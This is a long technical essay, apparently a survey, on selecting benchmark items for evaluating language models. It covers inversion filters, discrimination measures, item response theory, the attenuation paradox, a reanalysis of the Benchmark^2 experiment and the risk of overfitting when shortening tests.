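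Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks to search for items on which stronger models do worse. For each item, they fitted two curves for the chance of giving the official answer as models get stronger, one rising toward certainty and the other falling toward zero. They flagged the 874 items that the falling curve fitted better. Of these, 81 percent were mislabeled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged items. The official answer to one flagged item was that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. GPT-5.4 made these judgments by combining those of several strong models, so the check may be somewhat biased toward strong models' answers.

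Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) give evidence for the other explanation in *On the Limits of Scale*. They gave 29,386 questions about images to 19 models from four families and compared models within each family. In the categories where a smaller model was ahead by at least five questions, they found 4,342 questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Three raters examined a sample of 127 of these questions. By majority vote, they judged that the larger model was genuinely wrong on 84.3 percent and that the other 15.7 percent had bad labels or were ambiguous.

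Some of these gaps are far too large to be luck. On 150 jigsaw questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 45 that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model missed, and missed 9 that the larger model solved. Thirteen categories showed such reversals, where a smaller model beat a larger one, in at least three of the four families. However, the larger Qwen model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is doubtful that it should count as the stronger model. Excluding models of that type leaves 193 of the 375 reversals. Many are also small, and only about a third would pass a significance test, even without correcting for the number of comparisons. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the smaller models' typical lead from eight questions to zero, though a quarter of the reversals persisted.

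*On the Limits of Scale* finds that most suspicious items are sound, while Land and Bikel's audit finds that most are faulty, but they define "suspicious" differently. Land and Bikel require a pattern across 114 models in which the strongest consistently reject the official answer. Saxena and colleagues count any question on which one smaller model beats one larger model, in categories where that happens often. The inversion rule of Qian and colleagues, which compares models within a family, is closer to the second definition. The items it flags are therefore more likely to be sound than the 81 percent figure suggests, though nobody in these studies checked the items Qian and colleagues dropped.

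Selecting items because they reverse the usual ranking also guarantees a reversed ranking on them. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) collects 115 benchmark problems on which small models score 66.1 percent and large ones 41.5 percent, and notes that small models did better on every one. The problems were selected because small models did better on them, so this would be true even if chance had produced some of the reversals.

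A wrong answer key, a lucky guess and a real strength all leave the same 1 for Y and 0 for X, so the response matrix can't show which one occurred. Asking both models the same questions repeatedly would help identify guesses, which rarely succeed several times in a row. Similarly, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* chapter adds a term to its statistical model for how well a particular model suits a particular item, and the variance of that term can't be separated from random noise unless models answer each item more than once. But repeated success could still come from a wrong answer key, a real strength or a memorized answer, and someone has to read the items to tell these apart.

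### Score spread

Designers often justify their selection of items by saying the items discriminate better. "Discriminate" has at least three meanings in the literature, and only some of them are closely related to stability.

Qian and colleagues measure how widely the scores differ. Their Discriminability Score is

DS = (standard deviation of the scores/mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

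For X and Y, DS is 0.05 on all 100 items, 0.11 on the 82 items and 0.20 on the 30 items. The 30 items have the widest spread, but their stability is 0.54, while the 82 items reach 1.00 with about half the spread. A wider spread need not raise stability, because the DS formula includes neither the standard error of the gaps nor the number of items. If the models scored 40 and 60 percent on a 3,000-item test, DS would be the same as on the 30-item test, but z would be ten times as large.

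Dividing by the mean also tends to give harder benchmarks a higher DS. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition on which 11 models scored 0 to 53 percent, has a DS of 0.74. ARC, a set of science questions on which they scored 56 to 95 percent, has a DS of 0.11. When Qian and colleagues selected items for spread alone, the Stability Score was 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the full benchmarks.

A related measure counts how many pairs of models an item separates. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. An item that k of the 12 models get right separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 pairs, so one that all 12 get right separates none and one that 11 get right separates 11. Items separated 22.9 percent of the pairs on average, and a third of the items accounted for 68.9 percent of all separations. The count doesn't depend on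 which models get an item right, so an item that only the six weakest models get right counts as much as one that only the six strongest get right.

The paper also points out that covering a subject and separating models are different goals in writing test items. Every competent model may correctly answer a question about a basic rule of securities law. The question is then useless for ranking those models, but a regulator testing a model's understanding of the law would still want it included.

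### Item-total correlation

The second meaning, the item-total correlation, also takes direction into account. It is the correlation, across models, between the result on one item and the score on the whole test. It is high when the models that do well overall get the item right and the others get it wrong. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) gives it as the standard definition of item discrimination in classical test theory, the older of the two main statistical approaches to exams. When results are either right or wrong, it is also called the point-biserial correlation.

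With only two models, the correlation is 1 for items that only the higher scorer gets right and −1 for items that only the lower scorer gets right. Y has the higher total, so this measure marks the 12 items that only X gets right as faulty. Dropping them leaves 88 items, on which Y leads by 68 right answers to 50, with a z of 4.76 and a stability of almost 1. On the same table, the inversion rule drops the 18 items that only Y gets right and makes X the certain winner. The winner depends only on whether the designer trusted the total score or the number of parameters.

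Choosing items by item-total correlation therefore tends to preserve the full benchmark's ranking of the models used to calculate the correlations, which is reassuring if that ranking is right. It also makes narrow leads more stable, even when they come from luck. If X and Y were truly tied, dropping the 12 items would turn Y's lucky lead into one that practically no resample could overturn.

*DatBench* (2026), which builds shorter tests for models that handle images and text, relies on this measure and is more optimistic about it. It argues that items with high discrimination "implicitly guarantee robust ranking" and that designers should maximize total discrimination instead of checking rankings. It favors the point-biserial correlation over fitted models, which it describes as unstable on small samples. Its criticism of rank correlation is partly right. When models differ greatly in strength,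 almost any items will reproduce their order, so a high tau is little evidence that the items are good. But high discrimination guarantees a robust ranking only to the extent that the total score accurately reflects the models' strength.

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) chose 100-item subsets to widen the gaps between neighboring models, then measured how well the subsets' rankings of Qwen3 models agreed with those of the full benchmarks, using tau. When Qwen3 models guided the selection, tau was 1.000 on five benchmarks and 0.966 on GSM8K. On the MATH benchmark, tau fell to 0.753 when older Qwen2.5 models guided the selection and to 0.720 when a mixture of models did. The gaps between neighboring models were still wider than on the full benchmark, even though some models changed order.

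Items with high discrimination can also be more sensitive to the evaluation setup. Parupudi found a correlation of 0.28 between an item's discrimination and how often its result changed between setups. On average, an item's result changed for 96 percent of models among the 100 most discriminating items, compared with 85 percent among items in general. The number of models that came first under at least one setup rose from four on the full benchmark to an average of 5.1 on 100 random items and 5.7 on the 100 most discriminating ones. Most of this increase came from using fewer items, and the rest came from choosing the most discriminating ones.

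The same study shows how coarse these measurements are. With 12 models, only 36 items clearly belonged in the top 100, and 102 more were tied for the remaining 64 places. The number of possible winners ranged from four to seven, depending on how the ties were broken.

### The slope in item response theory

The third meaning comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each test-taker an ability and each item its own characteristics, and it predicts the chance of a right answer from both. The two-parameter version is

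P(right) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's slope, also called its discrimination. The chance of success is one half when θ equals b and climbs toward 1 as ability rises past b. The slope determines how steeply it climbs. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same slope.

A higher slope usually raises stability, because it widens the expected gap between two models and makes each answer less random. The table shows this for two models one unit of ability apart and a test of ten identical items. Stability is calculated from the expected z with the formula at the start of this section.

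| Slope | Difficulty of the items | Stronger model's chance | Weaker model's chance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Midway between the models | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Midway between the models | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Two units below the weaker model | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Two units below the weaker model | above 0.999 | 0.998 | about 0 |

The last two rows show the exception. If the items are too easy for both models, a steep slope makes both succeed almost every time, so nearly every test ends in a tie. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that slope has the largest effect when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability.

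For this reason, a benchmark can be reliable on average and useless for the best models. The *Reliability* chapter gives a formula for the reliability of a test at one level of ability:

reliability at θ = 1 − 1/(I × variance of ability), where I is the sum of P(1 − P) over all items

Under the Rasch model, if abilities have a variance of 1, a test of 100 items whose difficulty matches a model's ability has a reliability of 0.96 for that model. The same test has a reliability of 0.43 for a model whose ability is four units above the items' difficulty. A single reliability figure for the whole leaderboard doesn't show this difference.

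The slopes also act as weights. In the Rasch model, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many items it gets right. In the two-parameter model, an item with a slope of 2 counts twice as much as one with a slope of 1, so the ranking can change even if no items are dropped. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, compared the ability ranking with the ranking by plain accuracy on seven benchmarks, six of which had results for 2,211 models. The more the slopes varied within a benchmark, the less the two rankings resembled each other. Their method doesn't allow negative slopes, so an item that weak models get right and strong models get wrong ends up with a slope of about zero, which has much the same effect as deleting it.

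Both versions assume that a model with more ability has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that real models also differ in which items favor them. The paper's model places every language model and item in a space, and the distance between them affects the chance of success. In this kind of model, Y could be weaker than X overall and still have a real advantage on a group of items. The two-parameter model cannot represent this, so if it ranks X higher, it treats Y's 18 successes as luck.

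Slopes are also hard to estimate because most benchmarks have results from only a few models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) split its models into two halves and fitted the slopes separately in each. The 25 steepest items in one half kept only 28 percent of their slope in the other half on AdvBench, and 38 percent on HarmBench, both of which test whether models refuse harmful requests. These items had ranked as the steepest partly because chance had inflated their estimated slopes. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme slopes toward ordinary values raised the figures to 68 percent on AdvBench and 76 percent on HarmBench.

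### The attenuation paradox

Exam researchers noticed decades ago that items can be too discriminating. They distinguish reliability, the consistency of scores across equivalent tests, from validity, which here means the correlation between test scores and true ability. The two rise together only up to a point.

Harold Gulliksen described the problem in 1945. To maximize reliability, a designer should choose items that correlate strongly with one another and that about half of the test-takers get right. In the extreme case, half of the test-takers would get every item right and the other half would get none right. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, quotes Gulliksen's view that this result is "not desirable for obvious reasons". The scores would be perfectly repeatable, but the best student and one slightly above the middle would get the same score.

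Tucker (1946), in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*, worked out where the turning point lies. He assumed that ability follows a bell curve, and that all items are equivalent and that the chance of success on each follows a smooth S-shaped curve. For a test of 100 items, validity was highest when the correlation between two items was below 0.3. If half of the test-takers pass each item, his assumptions lead to these formulas for n items with a correlation of r:

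reliability = nr/(1 + (n − 1)r)

validity = 0.80 × √(n × sin(πr/2)/(1 + (n − 1)r))

| Correlation between items | Reliability of 100 items | Validity of 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Validity peaks at a correlation of about 0.22 and then declines, while reliability keeps rising.

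Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. She objected that the field's most basic concept should be something a test can't have too much of, and that reliability does not meet that requirement.

Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, reproduced the effect in a simulation. He kept a 40-item test fixed and varied the spread of ability among test-takers, using 1,000 simulated groups of 114 people. Reliability rose steadily as the groups became more varied, but validity leveled off and then fell once the standard deviation of ability passed 2 units. Widening the range of abilities has much the same effect as making the slopes steeper, so a leaderboard that mixes very weak and very strong models could show a similar pattern.

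The paradox differs from the reversal of X and Y because items that are too much alike make models tie but leave the remaining pairs in the correct order. The measured stability then depends on how the statistic treats ties. Suppose that in every draw, the same ten of 20 models get everything right and the other ten get everything wrong. Classical reliability is 1. If ties count as zero, the Stability Score is 100/190, or 0.53, because only 100 of the 190 pairs have an order. A common variant called tau-b leaves out the tied pairs and would give 1.

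Frederic Lord replied to Loevinger in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954). He argued that the ordinary correlation is the wrong measure because it assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability. With a coefficient that allows for a curve, the paradox still appears, but over a smaller range. He also thought people had a "greatly magnified" idea of how often it occurs in actual achievement and aptitude tests.

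The table supports Lord on the size of the effect. Raising the correlation between items from 0.20 to 0.50 lowers validity by about 0.03, and part of that loss comes from the bend in the curve, which doesn't affect anyone's rank. Items that correlate too weakly do more harm. Tucker himself, as quoted by Engelhard in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, thought it "safer for the reliabilities to be too high." But Lord's reassurance concerned ordinary exams. A designer who keeps only the most discriminating third of a benchmark's items is deliberately raising the correlation between them, and could raise it beyond that of the exams Lord had in mind.

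Lord also argued that a single validity figure for a whole group averages over very different cases, and that it is more basic to ask how well a test supports a particular decision about a particular person. A test made of similar items is excellent for deciding whether a model exceeds one fixed threshold, but it is poor for ranking models that are all well above that threshold.

In *Resolving the attenuation paradox* (1994), Engelhard, a proponent of the Rasch model, recommends dropping the items with the highest discrimination as well as those with the lowest, and keeping items with similar slopes and varied difficulties. The two-parameter model instead keeps the steep items and gives them more weight. Engelhard cites an argument by Geoff Masters that a very steep item may be biased, for example because stronger students had more opportunity to learn that material. Similarly, a benchmark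 question that leaked into the training data of only the newest and strongest models would have one of the highest slopes on the test, because those models would get it right and the others would mostly get it wrong.

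## An experiment that measured the trade-off

In *Benchmark^2*, Qian and colleagues measured stability and ranking agreement on the same shortened benchmarks. In one series of results, stability rose from 0.52 to 1.00 as the selection got stricter, while tau with the full ranking fell from 0.98 to 0.87.

They used 15 benchmarks, five each in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. The 11 models came from four families:

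- DeepSeek-R1-Distill (small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1), with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters
- Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion
- Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion
- Qwen3, with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion

Of the 55 pairs of models, 10 are within a family and 45 are across families.

The researchers selected items by two properties. One is the inversion rate, the share of within-family pairs that show an inversion on the item. They convert this rate into a score called Capability Alignment Deviation, or CAD:

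CAD = e^(−12 × inversion rate)

Despite the name, a higher CAD score is better, and an item with no inversions scores 1. The constant 12 came from a comparison of how well eight values spread benchmarks across the scale from 0 to 1. The runner-up, 9, did almost as well, so a CAD score has no natural unit and only the order of the items matters.

The other property, measured by DS, is how much an item adds to the spread of scores. After each selection, the researchers compared the new ranking with the full one and calculated the Stability Score from 100 resampled rankings.

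### Two filters, separately and together

| Items selected | Tau with the full ranking | Stability Score | DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Random selection | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.02 |
| Score spread only (top 35%) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Inversion filter only (CAD above 0.15) | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The two filters together raise stability by 0.10 over a random selection, which is five times the random selection's margin of 0.02. They do not measurably improve agreement with the full ranking. Among 11 models, reversing one pair lowers tau by 2/55, or 0.036. Tau is higher for the selected items than for random items by about half that amount, while the margin on the random figure is about the full amount.

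Used alone, the inversion filter raises stability by 0.02, and selecting for spread lowers it by 0.09. The drop is probably because DS ignores which models come out ahead. Selecting items of medium difficulty, which separate the most pairs of models, gave nearly the same results as selecting for spread (a tau of 0.93, a Stability Score of 0.51 and a DS of 0.47). Many of these items separate the models in the "wrong" direction. The inversion filter removes some of them, which could explain why the two filters work better together than alone.

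A much cruder rule, keeping the items that most models get right, was almost as good for stability. It gave a Stability Score of 0.68 without using model size, though tau fell to 0.87. Rules with similar stability can differ widely in tau. Keeping the shortest items gave a stability of 0.62 and a tau of 0.76, while the inversion filter gave nearly the same stability with a tau of 0.93.

The researchers also tried selecting whole benchmarks, keeping those that rank models as peer benchmarks do. Combined with the inversion filter, this produced a stability of 0.78 and a tau of 0.67, or about nine reversed pairs. Dropping whole benchmarks changes the mix of skills tested, so some of the loss in ranking agreement is unrelated to the quality of individual items.

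### Decoding the thresholds

Qian and colleagues repeated the selection with different minimum CAD scores. The second column below is inferred from their formula, not reported in their paper.

| Minimum CAD score | Inversions allowed per item | Items that pass | Tau with the full ranking | Stability Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 58% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 84% | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 95% | 0.96 | 0.55 |
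| 0.01 | 3 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| None | Any number | 100% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

If an item's inversion rate is its number of inversions, k, divided by the 10 within-family pairs, its CAD score is e^(−1.2k), which is 1.00 for no inversions, 0.30 for one, 0.09 for two, 0.03 for three and 0.008 for four. Averaging the rate within each family first would give some items slightly different scores, but any item with an inversion would still score at most 0.37, below the strictest threshold.

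The constant needs checking because the paper seems to use two values. On SIQA, a test of social common sense, the four families have CAD scores between 0.20 and 0.27, but a table of confidence intervals gives the whole benchmark 0.49. Halving the constant to 6 would replace every score with its square root, which roughly reconciles the two tables on 14 of the 15 benchmarks. But the thresholds fit a constant of 12. No item can have more than seven inversions, because a family of three models can produce at most two and the Llama pair at most one. With a constant of 6, an item with seven inversions would score 0.015, so a threshold of 0.01 would remove nothing, but in the experiment it removed 2 percent of the items.

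On this reading, the most stable selection contains only items on which no smaller model beat a larger model from the same family. No draw from these items can put a smaller model ahead of a larger one in its family, just as no draw from the 82 items could put Y ahead of X.

The first step in the series, removing the 2 percent of items with four or more inversions, raised both stability and tau, though tau rose by less than one pair's worth. After that, each stricter threshold raised stability and lowered tau, and the two strictest account for most of the change.

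Some inversions happen by chance. Suppose the larger model has an 80 percent chance of solving an item and the smaller one a 60 percent chance. If their results are independent, the item produces an inversion 12 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.2). The paper does not make clear how much of this randomness comes from the models' answers. According to its appendix, the models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, but its table of settings lists a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, which make a model choose among likely words at random. If the table is right, running the same models again would give a different set of inversions and so a different selection.

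### Why the inversion filter doesn't explain 1.00

The inversion filter controls only the 10 pairs of models within the same family, which contribute at most 10/55, or 0.18, to the Stability Score. The other 45 pairs can still change order. Of the 2,048 possible patterns of right and wrong answers across 11 models, 192 contain no inversion. In some of these, the largest Qwen3 model succeeds and the largest Qwen2.5 model fails, and in others the reverse happens.

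A score of 1.00 requires nearly every draw to produce the same ranking. A single evenly matched pair of models would lower it to 54/55, or 0.98. Close pairs across model families are common on the full benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the largest Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models both score 86.6 percent. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both score 61.8.

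The filter for score spread probably contributed to the result. The last row of the threshold table, which has no inversion filter, has the same tau and stability as selection for spread alone, rather than the full benchmark's tau of 1.00 and stability of 0.59. The row for 0.15 matches the result for both filters. The researchers therefore seem to have applied the spread filter in every row and used the "items that pass" column for the share that passes the inversion filter alone. Selecting for spread alone gave a stability of only 0.50, so the spread filter can't fully explain the result.

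### How many items each draw contained

How the paper drew its samples may matter more than the filters, but its description of the method is unclear. Even the score of 0.59 for full benchmarks is hard to explain if the samples were large.

MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, is a useful check. EvalScope's *MMLU-Pro*, a documentation page for the toolkit that Qian and colleagues used to run the models, lists 12,032 questions. If each draw took 35 percent of them, or 4,211, and two models typically disagreed on 30 percent of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 0.8 points. Only four of the 55 pairs in the published scores are less than 3.6 points apart, so the other 51 would keep their order in practically every draw. The Stability Score would be at least 51/55, or 0.93, even if the order of the four close pairs were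 random. It would fall to 0.59 only if each draw contained about 20 questions.

MMLU-Pro is one of the largest of the 15 benchmarks, and smaller ones, such as AIME 2024 with only 30 problems, would be less stable. But the same calculation gives a little under 0.8 for draws of 175 problems from MATH-500, so small benchmarks would have to be very unstable to pull the average down to 0.59. For comparison, half-size draws from *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* imply a Stability Score of at least 0.79, although its top ten models are more closely matched than the 11 models here.

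The random selection has the same stability as the full benchmark, 0.59, though it presumably contains about a third as many items. This also suggests that the draws from both sets had the same size, because if each draw were as large as the set it came from, the smaller set would give noisier rankings.

Small draws of a fixed size would make a score of 1.00 harder to reach, unless the filters left no more items than a draw required. In that case, drawing without replacement would return the whole set every time and give a score of 1.00. This could happen on AIME 2024, but it is implausible on MMLU-Pro, which would still have thousands of items if the filters kept roughly the average share. None of these explanations fits all the figures. The resampling code or a count of the distinct items in each draw would settle the question.

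The doubt affects the strictest row most. The rise from 0.59 to 0.69 may be real, but its size depends on the same unknown procedure. Qian and colleagues also picked the 0.15 threshold and the 35 percent cut because those settings gave the best balance in these results, so a new experiment using them would probably show a smaller gain.

### Why the ranking changed

Qian and colleagues attribute the tau of 0.87 at the strictest threshold to "insufficient instances". That doesn't explain it well, because too few items would normally make a ranking less stable, and here stability rose to its maximum. When they separately varied how many items they kept, tau was 0.93 with 35 percent of the items and 0.88 with 10 percent. If the spread filter kept 35 percent of the items that passed the strictest threshold, about 20 percent of the originals would remain, and tau should have been around 0.90. The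 gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is smaller than the change from one pair of models swapping order, so it could be noise.

The inversion filter alone gives a better test because it keeps 84 percent of the items. Judging by the tau of 0.91 for the much smaller random selection, a random selection of that size should have a tau of about 0.96 or more, whereas the filtered set had 0.93. The difference is still only about one pair, but it suggests that the kind of items removed mattered as well as the number.

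The published scores on the full benchmarks allow 150 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The larger model scores higher in 149 and ties in one, where the two smallest DeepSeek models have the same score on AIME 2024. The filter therefore had no order within a family to reverse. Apart from ties, the three or four reversals that a tau of 0.87 implies must all be between models of different families.

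This can happen because a family's largest model got the item wrong in every inversion it is part of, so removing those items takes away none of its correct answers. The smallest model got the item right in its inversions, so it loses a correct answer each time. Both can also lose correct answers to inversions in other families, but overall the filter should favor models that are the largest in their family. On OlympiadBench, for example, it would probably put the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ahead of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which has a larger relative. This is a prediction from the rule, since the published results don't trace individual reversals to the items removed. Qian and colleagues report that most of the changes were small shifts among models in the middle of the ranking.

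The experiment was therefore an easy test for the inversion filter. When a smaller model really is ahead on a whole benchmark, the filter can reverse the pair, as it did with X and Y. Saxena and colleagues found such a case among models that handle images and text. On BLINK, a 1,901-question test of visual perception, the 4-billion-parameter Molmo 2 model scored 63.5 percent and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.3 percent.

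Size more reliably predicts which model will score higher when the difference in size is large. In the same study, the smallest model in a family beat the largest by at least five questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons on individual question categories. Across all pairs of sizes, however, the larger model was ahead in just 74.8 percent of comparisons, and more than half of the 375 cases in which the smaller one led by at least five questions involved neighboring sizes. A designer could reduce the risk by counting inversions only between models that differ greatly in size, though this leaves fewer pairs. In the *Benchmark^2* experiment, using only the smallest and largest model in each family would leave four pairs per item.

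Mislabeled items would justify some of the removals, but probably not most of them. Land and Bikel fitted curves to 19,164 items and flagged 874. The error rates they found among flagged and unflagged items imply that about 7 percent of all the items were flawed. In the *Benchmark^2* experiment, the strictest inversion threshold removes 42 percent of items, so most of the removed items were sound unless those benchmarks have far more errors. The threshold of 0.15 removes 16 percent, more than twice the estimated share of flawed items.

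### Three models left out of the selection

The scores in these tables come from the same models that were used to select the items. As a check, Qian and colleagues ranked three models not used in the selection among the original 11, and compared each new model's rank on the selected items with its rank on the full benchmarks. The three were the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

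| Area | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.0 |
| General reasoning | 1.0 |
| Knowledge and understanding | 1.3 |
| All areas together | 1.0 |

The smallest base model ranked last of 14 in every area on both versions, and a model that far behind would probably stay last on almost any selection of items. All the movement came from the other two base models, which moved a combined three places in general reasoning (an average of 1.5 each) and four in knowledge and understanding (an average of 2 each).

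The new models are also closely related to three of the 11 models used to choose the items. Those 11 included the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so many of the same items are probably easy or hard for their base versions. A model from an unrelated family would be a harder test. DS, the measure of spread, also depends on which models are included. For MMLU-Pro, the paper gives DS a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.64. Resampling 12,032 questions could not change the scores enough to produce an interval that wide, so the width must come mainly from resampling the 11 models.

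## Whether selected items rank new models and new questions correctly

Suppose that 20 equally good models answer 100 items, so that their ranking is pure luck, and a designer wants a ten-item version of the test. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten items. A computer search through enough of them will find a set that closely reproduces the ranking, but the match won't hold for new models or new items. If 20 other equally good models took the test, the tau between their rankings on the ten items and on all 100 would average about 0.2, and only because the ten items are part of the 100. If the original 20 models answered 100 new items, the tau between their old ten-item ranking and their new ranking would average 0.

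The search in this example overfits, meaning it adapts to chance patterns in the data it uses. Any method that selects items using models' results can overfit, so the designer has to check the selection against a hold-out, which is a set of results that were not used to make it.

To hold out models, the designer splits them into two groups, selects items using only the first group's results, and compares the second group's ranking on the selected items with its ranking on all the items. To hold out items, the designer splits them into two halves, selects items from the first half, and compares the models' ranking on the selected items with their ranking on the second half.

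The ceiling on tau differs between the two tests. When only models are held out, selecting every item gives a tau of 1, because the selected items are then the whole reference. When items are held out, even selecting every item in the first half won't exactly reproduce the ranking from the second half. In both tests, the fair baseline is a random selection of the same number of items, which can't overfit.

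The models used to select items also need to be unrelated to the models used to test the selection. Two versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so a selection that works for one version will probably work for the other. This weakened the check by Qian and colleagues, because the three new models they tested were closely related to models used in the selection.

### Six queries instead of 50

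Search-engine researchers want shorter tests because people have to judge by hand which documents are relevant to each query. Guiver and colleagues looked for small sets of queries that could replace the 50 in a TREC test. They had scores for 96 runs (a run is a search system with particular settings) on every query. For each set size, they searched for the set on which the runs' average scores correlated most with their averages over all 50 queries, and the set on which they correlated least.

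The best set reached a correlation of 0.95 with six queries. Random sets needed 22 on average, and the worst sets needed 41. These figures are for the ordinary correlation between scores, but the pattern was much the same with tau.

There are too many sets to check them all, with about 2 trillion sets of 15 queries alone. For medium sizes, the researchers started from the best set they had found at the next smaller size and considered only sets that differed from it by at most three queries. At sizes where they could also check every set, this shortcut usually found one of the ten best.

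The search chose the six queries in hindsight. Guiver and colleagues pointed out that even if all sets of six were equally good in principle, the search would still return the luckiest one, and its advantage would vanish on new data. They tested this in two ways.

The first experiment split the 96 runs at random into two groups of 48, chose queries using one group and tested them on the other. The chosen query sets beat the average set in almost all cases, though they did worse than sets chosen with the second group's own results. This test was somewhat too easy because the random split could put minor variants of the same system in different groups.

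They then split the queries into two halves of 25 and kept all the runs. Scores on the single best query from one half had a correlation above 0.75 with scores on the other half. Random selection needed nine queries to reach that level. Sets of up to six chosen queries predicted the other half better than random sets drawn from that other half, although those random sets had the advantage of being part of the reference. The benefit shrank as the sets grew, and it must disappear at 25 queries, when every query in the half is included. Voorhees and Buckley's error-rate method, applied to the same split, also slightly favored the chosen sets.

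So part of the advantage was real. But neither test combined new runs with new queries, which a designer would need in order to rank future systems on future queries.

The best sets were not simply collections of the best individual queries. In one half of the data, the best set of nine queries and the best set of ten shared no queries. Among sets of 12 drawn from all 50 queries, one query appeared in three of the ten best sets and in six of the ten worst. Guiver and colleagues suggest that each group of similar queries reveals certain differences between systems, so a good set covers several groups. If so, selecting the items that rate highest individually, for example by item-total correlation, can produce a set in which many items reveal the same difference.

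Bad queries were more consistent than good ones. Two bad queries appeared in all ten of the worst 12-query sets and in none of the best sets. The researchers therefore think it may be easier to identify items to reject than items to keep.

They repeated some of the experiments on a second collection, with 50 queries and 56 runs, some of which searched across languages. The results were similar but noisier.

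### What hindsight can find in larger collections

Fifty queries is a small pool to choose from. Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues, in *Fewer Topics?*, repeated the search on collections of 149, 249 and 1,153 queries. In larger collections, the best set needed a smaller share of the queries to match the full ranking.

This is less encouraging than it sounds, because they compared every set with the full collection using the same runs that guided the search. A larger collection also gives a search more sets to choose from, so some of the improvement could be overfitting. Their curves show the best that a designer could do if they knew every run's results in advance.

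The worst sets were far worse than in the earlier study. In the collection of 1,153 queries, which had 26 runs, the search found a set of 250 queries whose ranking had a tau of −0.68 with the full ranking. A set of about 500 queries had a tau of 0, and one of about 900 had a tau of only 0.5. Such sets are extremely rare. Even the worst 1 percent of sets of 250 queries had an average tau of about 0.75, so a designer is very unlikely to draw a reversed ranking by chance. But even a large set can rank systems wrongly if the rule for choosing items happens to favor particular systems, as did the rule that removed 18 items from the test of X and Y.

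The best and worst sets of 100 queries also had many queries in common, about 40 in two of the collections. Adding one group of 60 queries to those 40 gave a ranking close to the full one, and adding a different 60 gave a ranking close to the reverse. This supports the idea that an item's value depends on the other items in the set, although the search method could have produced some of the overlap.

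A small set of queries that reproduces the full ranking still has less statistical power than the full collection. Roitero and colleagues ran a paired test on every pair of runs, first with the selected queries and then with the full collection. Small sets missed many of the differences that were significant on the full collection. The best sets missed fewer than random sets did, and both rarely showed a significant difference that the full collection lacked. A short test with a tau of 0.9 may therefore be unable to establish which of two close systems is better.

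They also tried grouping queries on which the runs score similarly and picking from each group in turn, which avoids searching through sets. This beat random selection only slightly, and only after they condensed each query's scores into a few numbers. One group usually contained 75 to 90 percent of the queries. Picking equally from every group gives that majority too little weight, which the researchers suspect is why grouping helped so little.

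### The smallest gap that a short test can order

A single tau doesn't tell a reader which pairs of models a short test can be trusted to order. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, answer that question with a measure they call the minimum detectable ability difference. They sort pairs of models into bins by their gap on the full benchmark, with a new bin every half a point, and calculate for each bin

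agreement = share of pairs that the short test puts in the same order as the full benchmark

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap between two models' scores at which agreement reaches 80 percent. If it is 5 points, the short test correctly orders models 5 points apart at least 80 percent of the time.

For random items, the minimum detectable difference follows approximately from the paired standard error. A short test orders a pair correctly 80 percent of the time when the gap is 0.84 standard errors. If two models disagree on 30 percent of items, as X and Y do, the minimum detectable difference with n random items is about 0.84 × √(0.30/n). That gives 6.5 points for 50 items and 4.6 for 100, close to the 6.3 and 4.4 measured on MMLU-Pro. Short tests of 500 items did better than the formula predicts. Many of them, including random ones, correctly ordered models 2 points apart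 more than 90 percent of the time, perhaps because models with similar scores disagree on fewer items.

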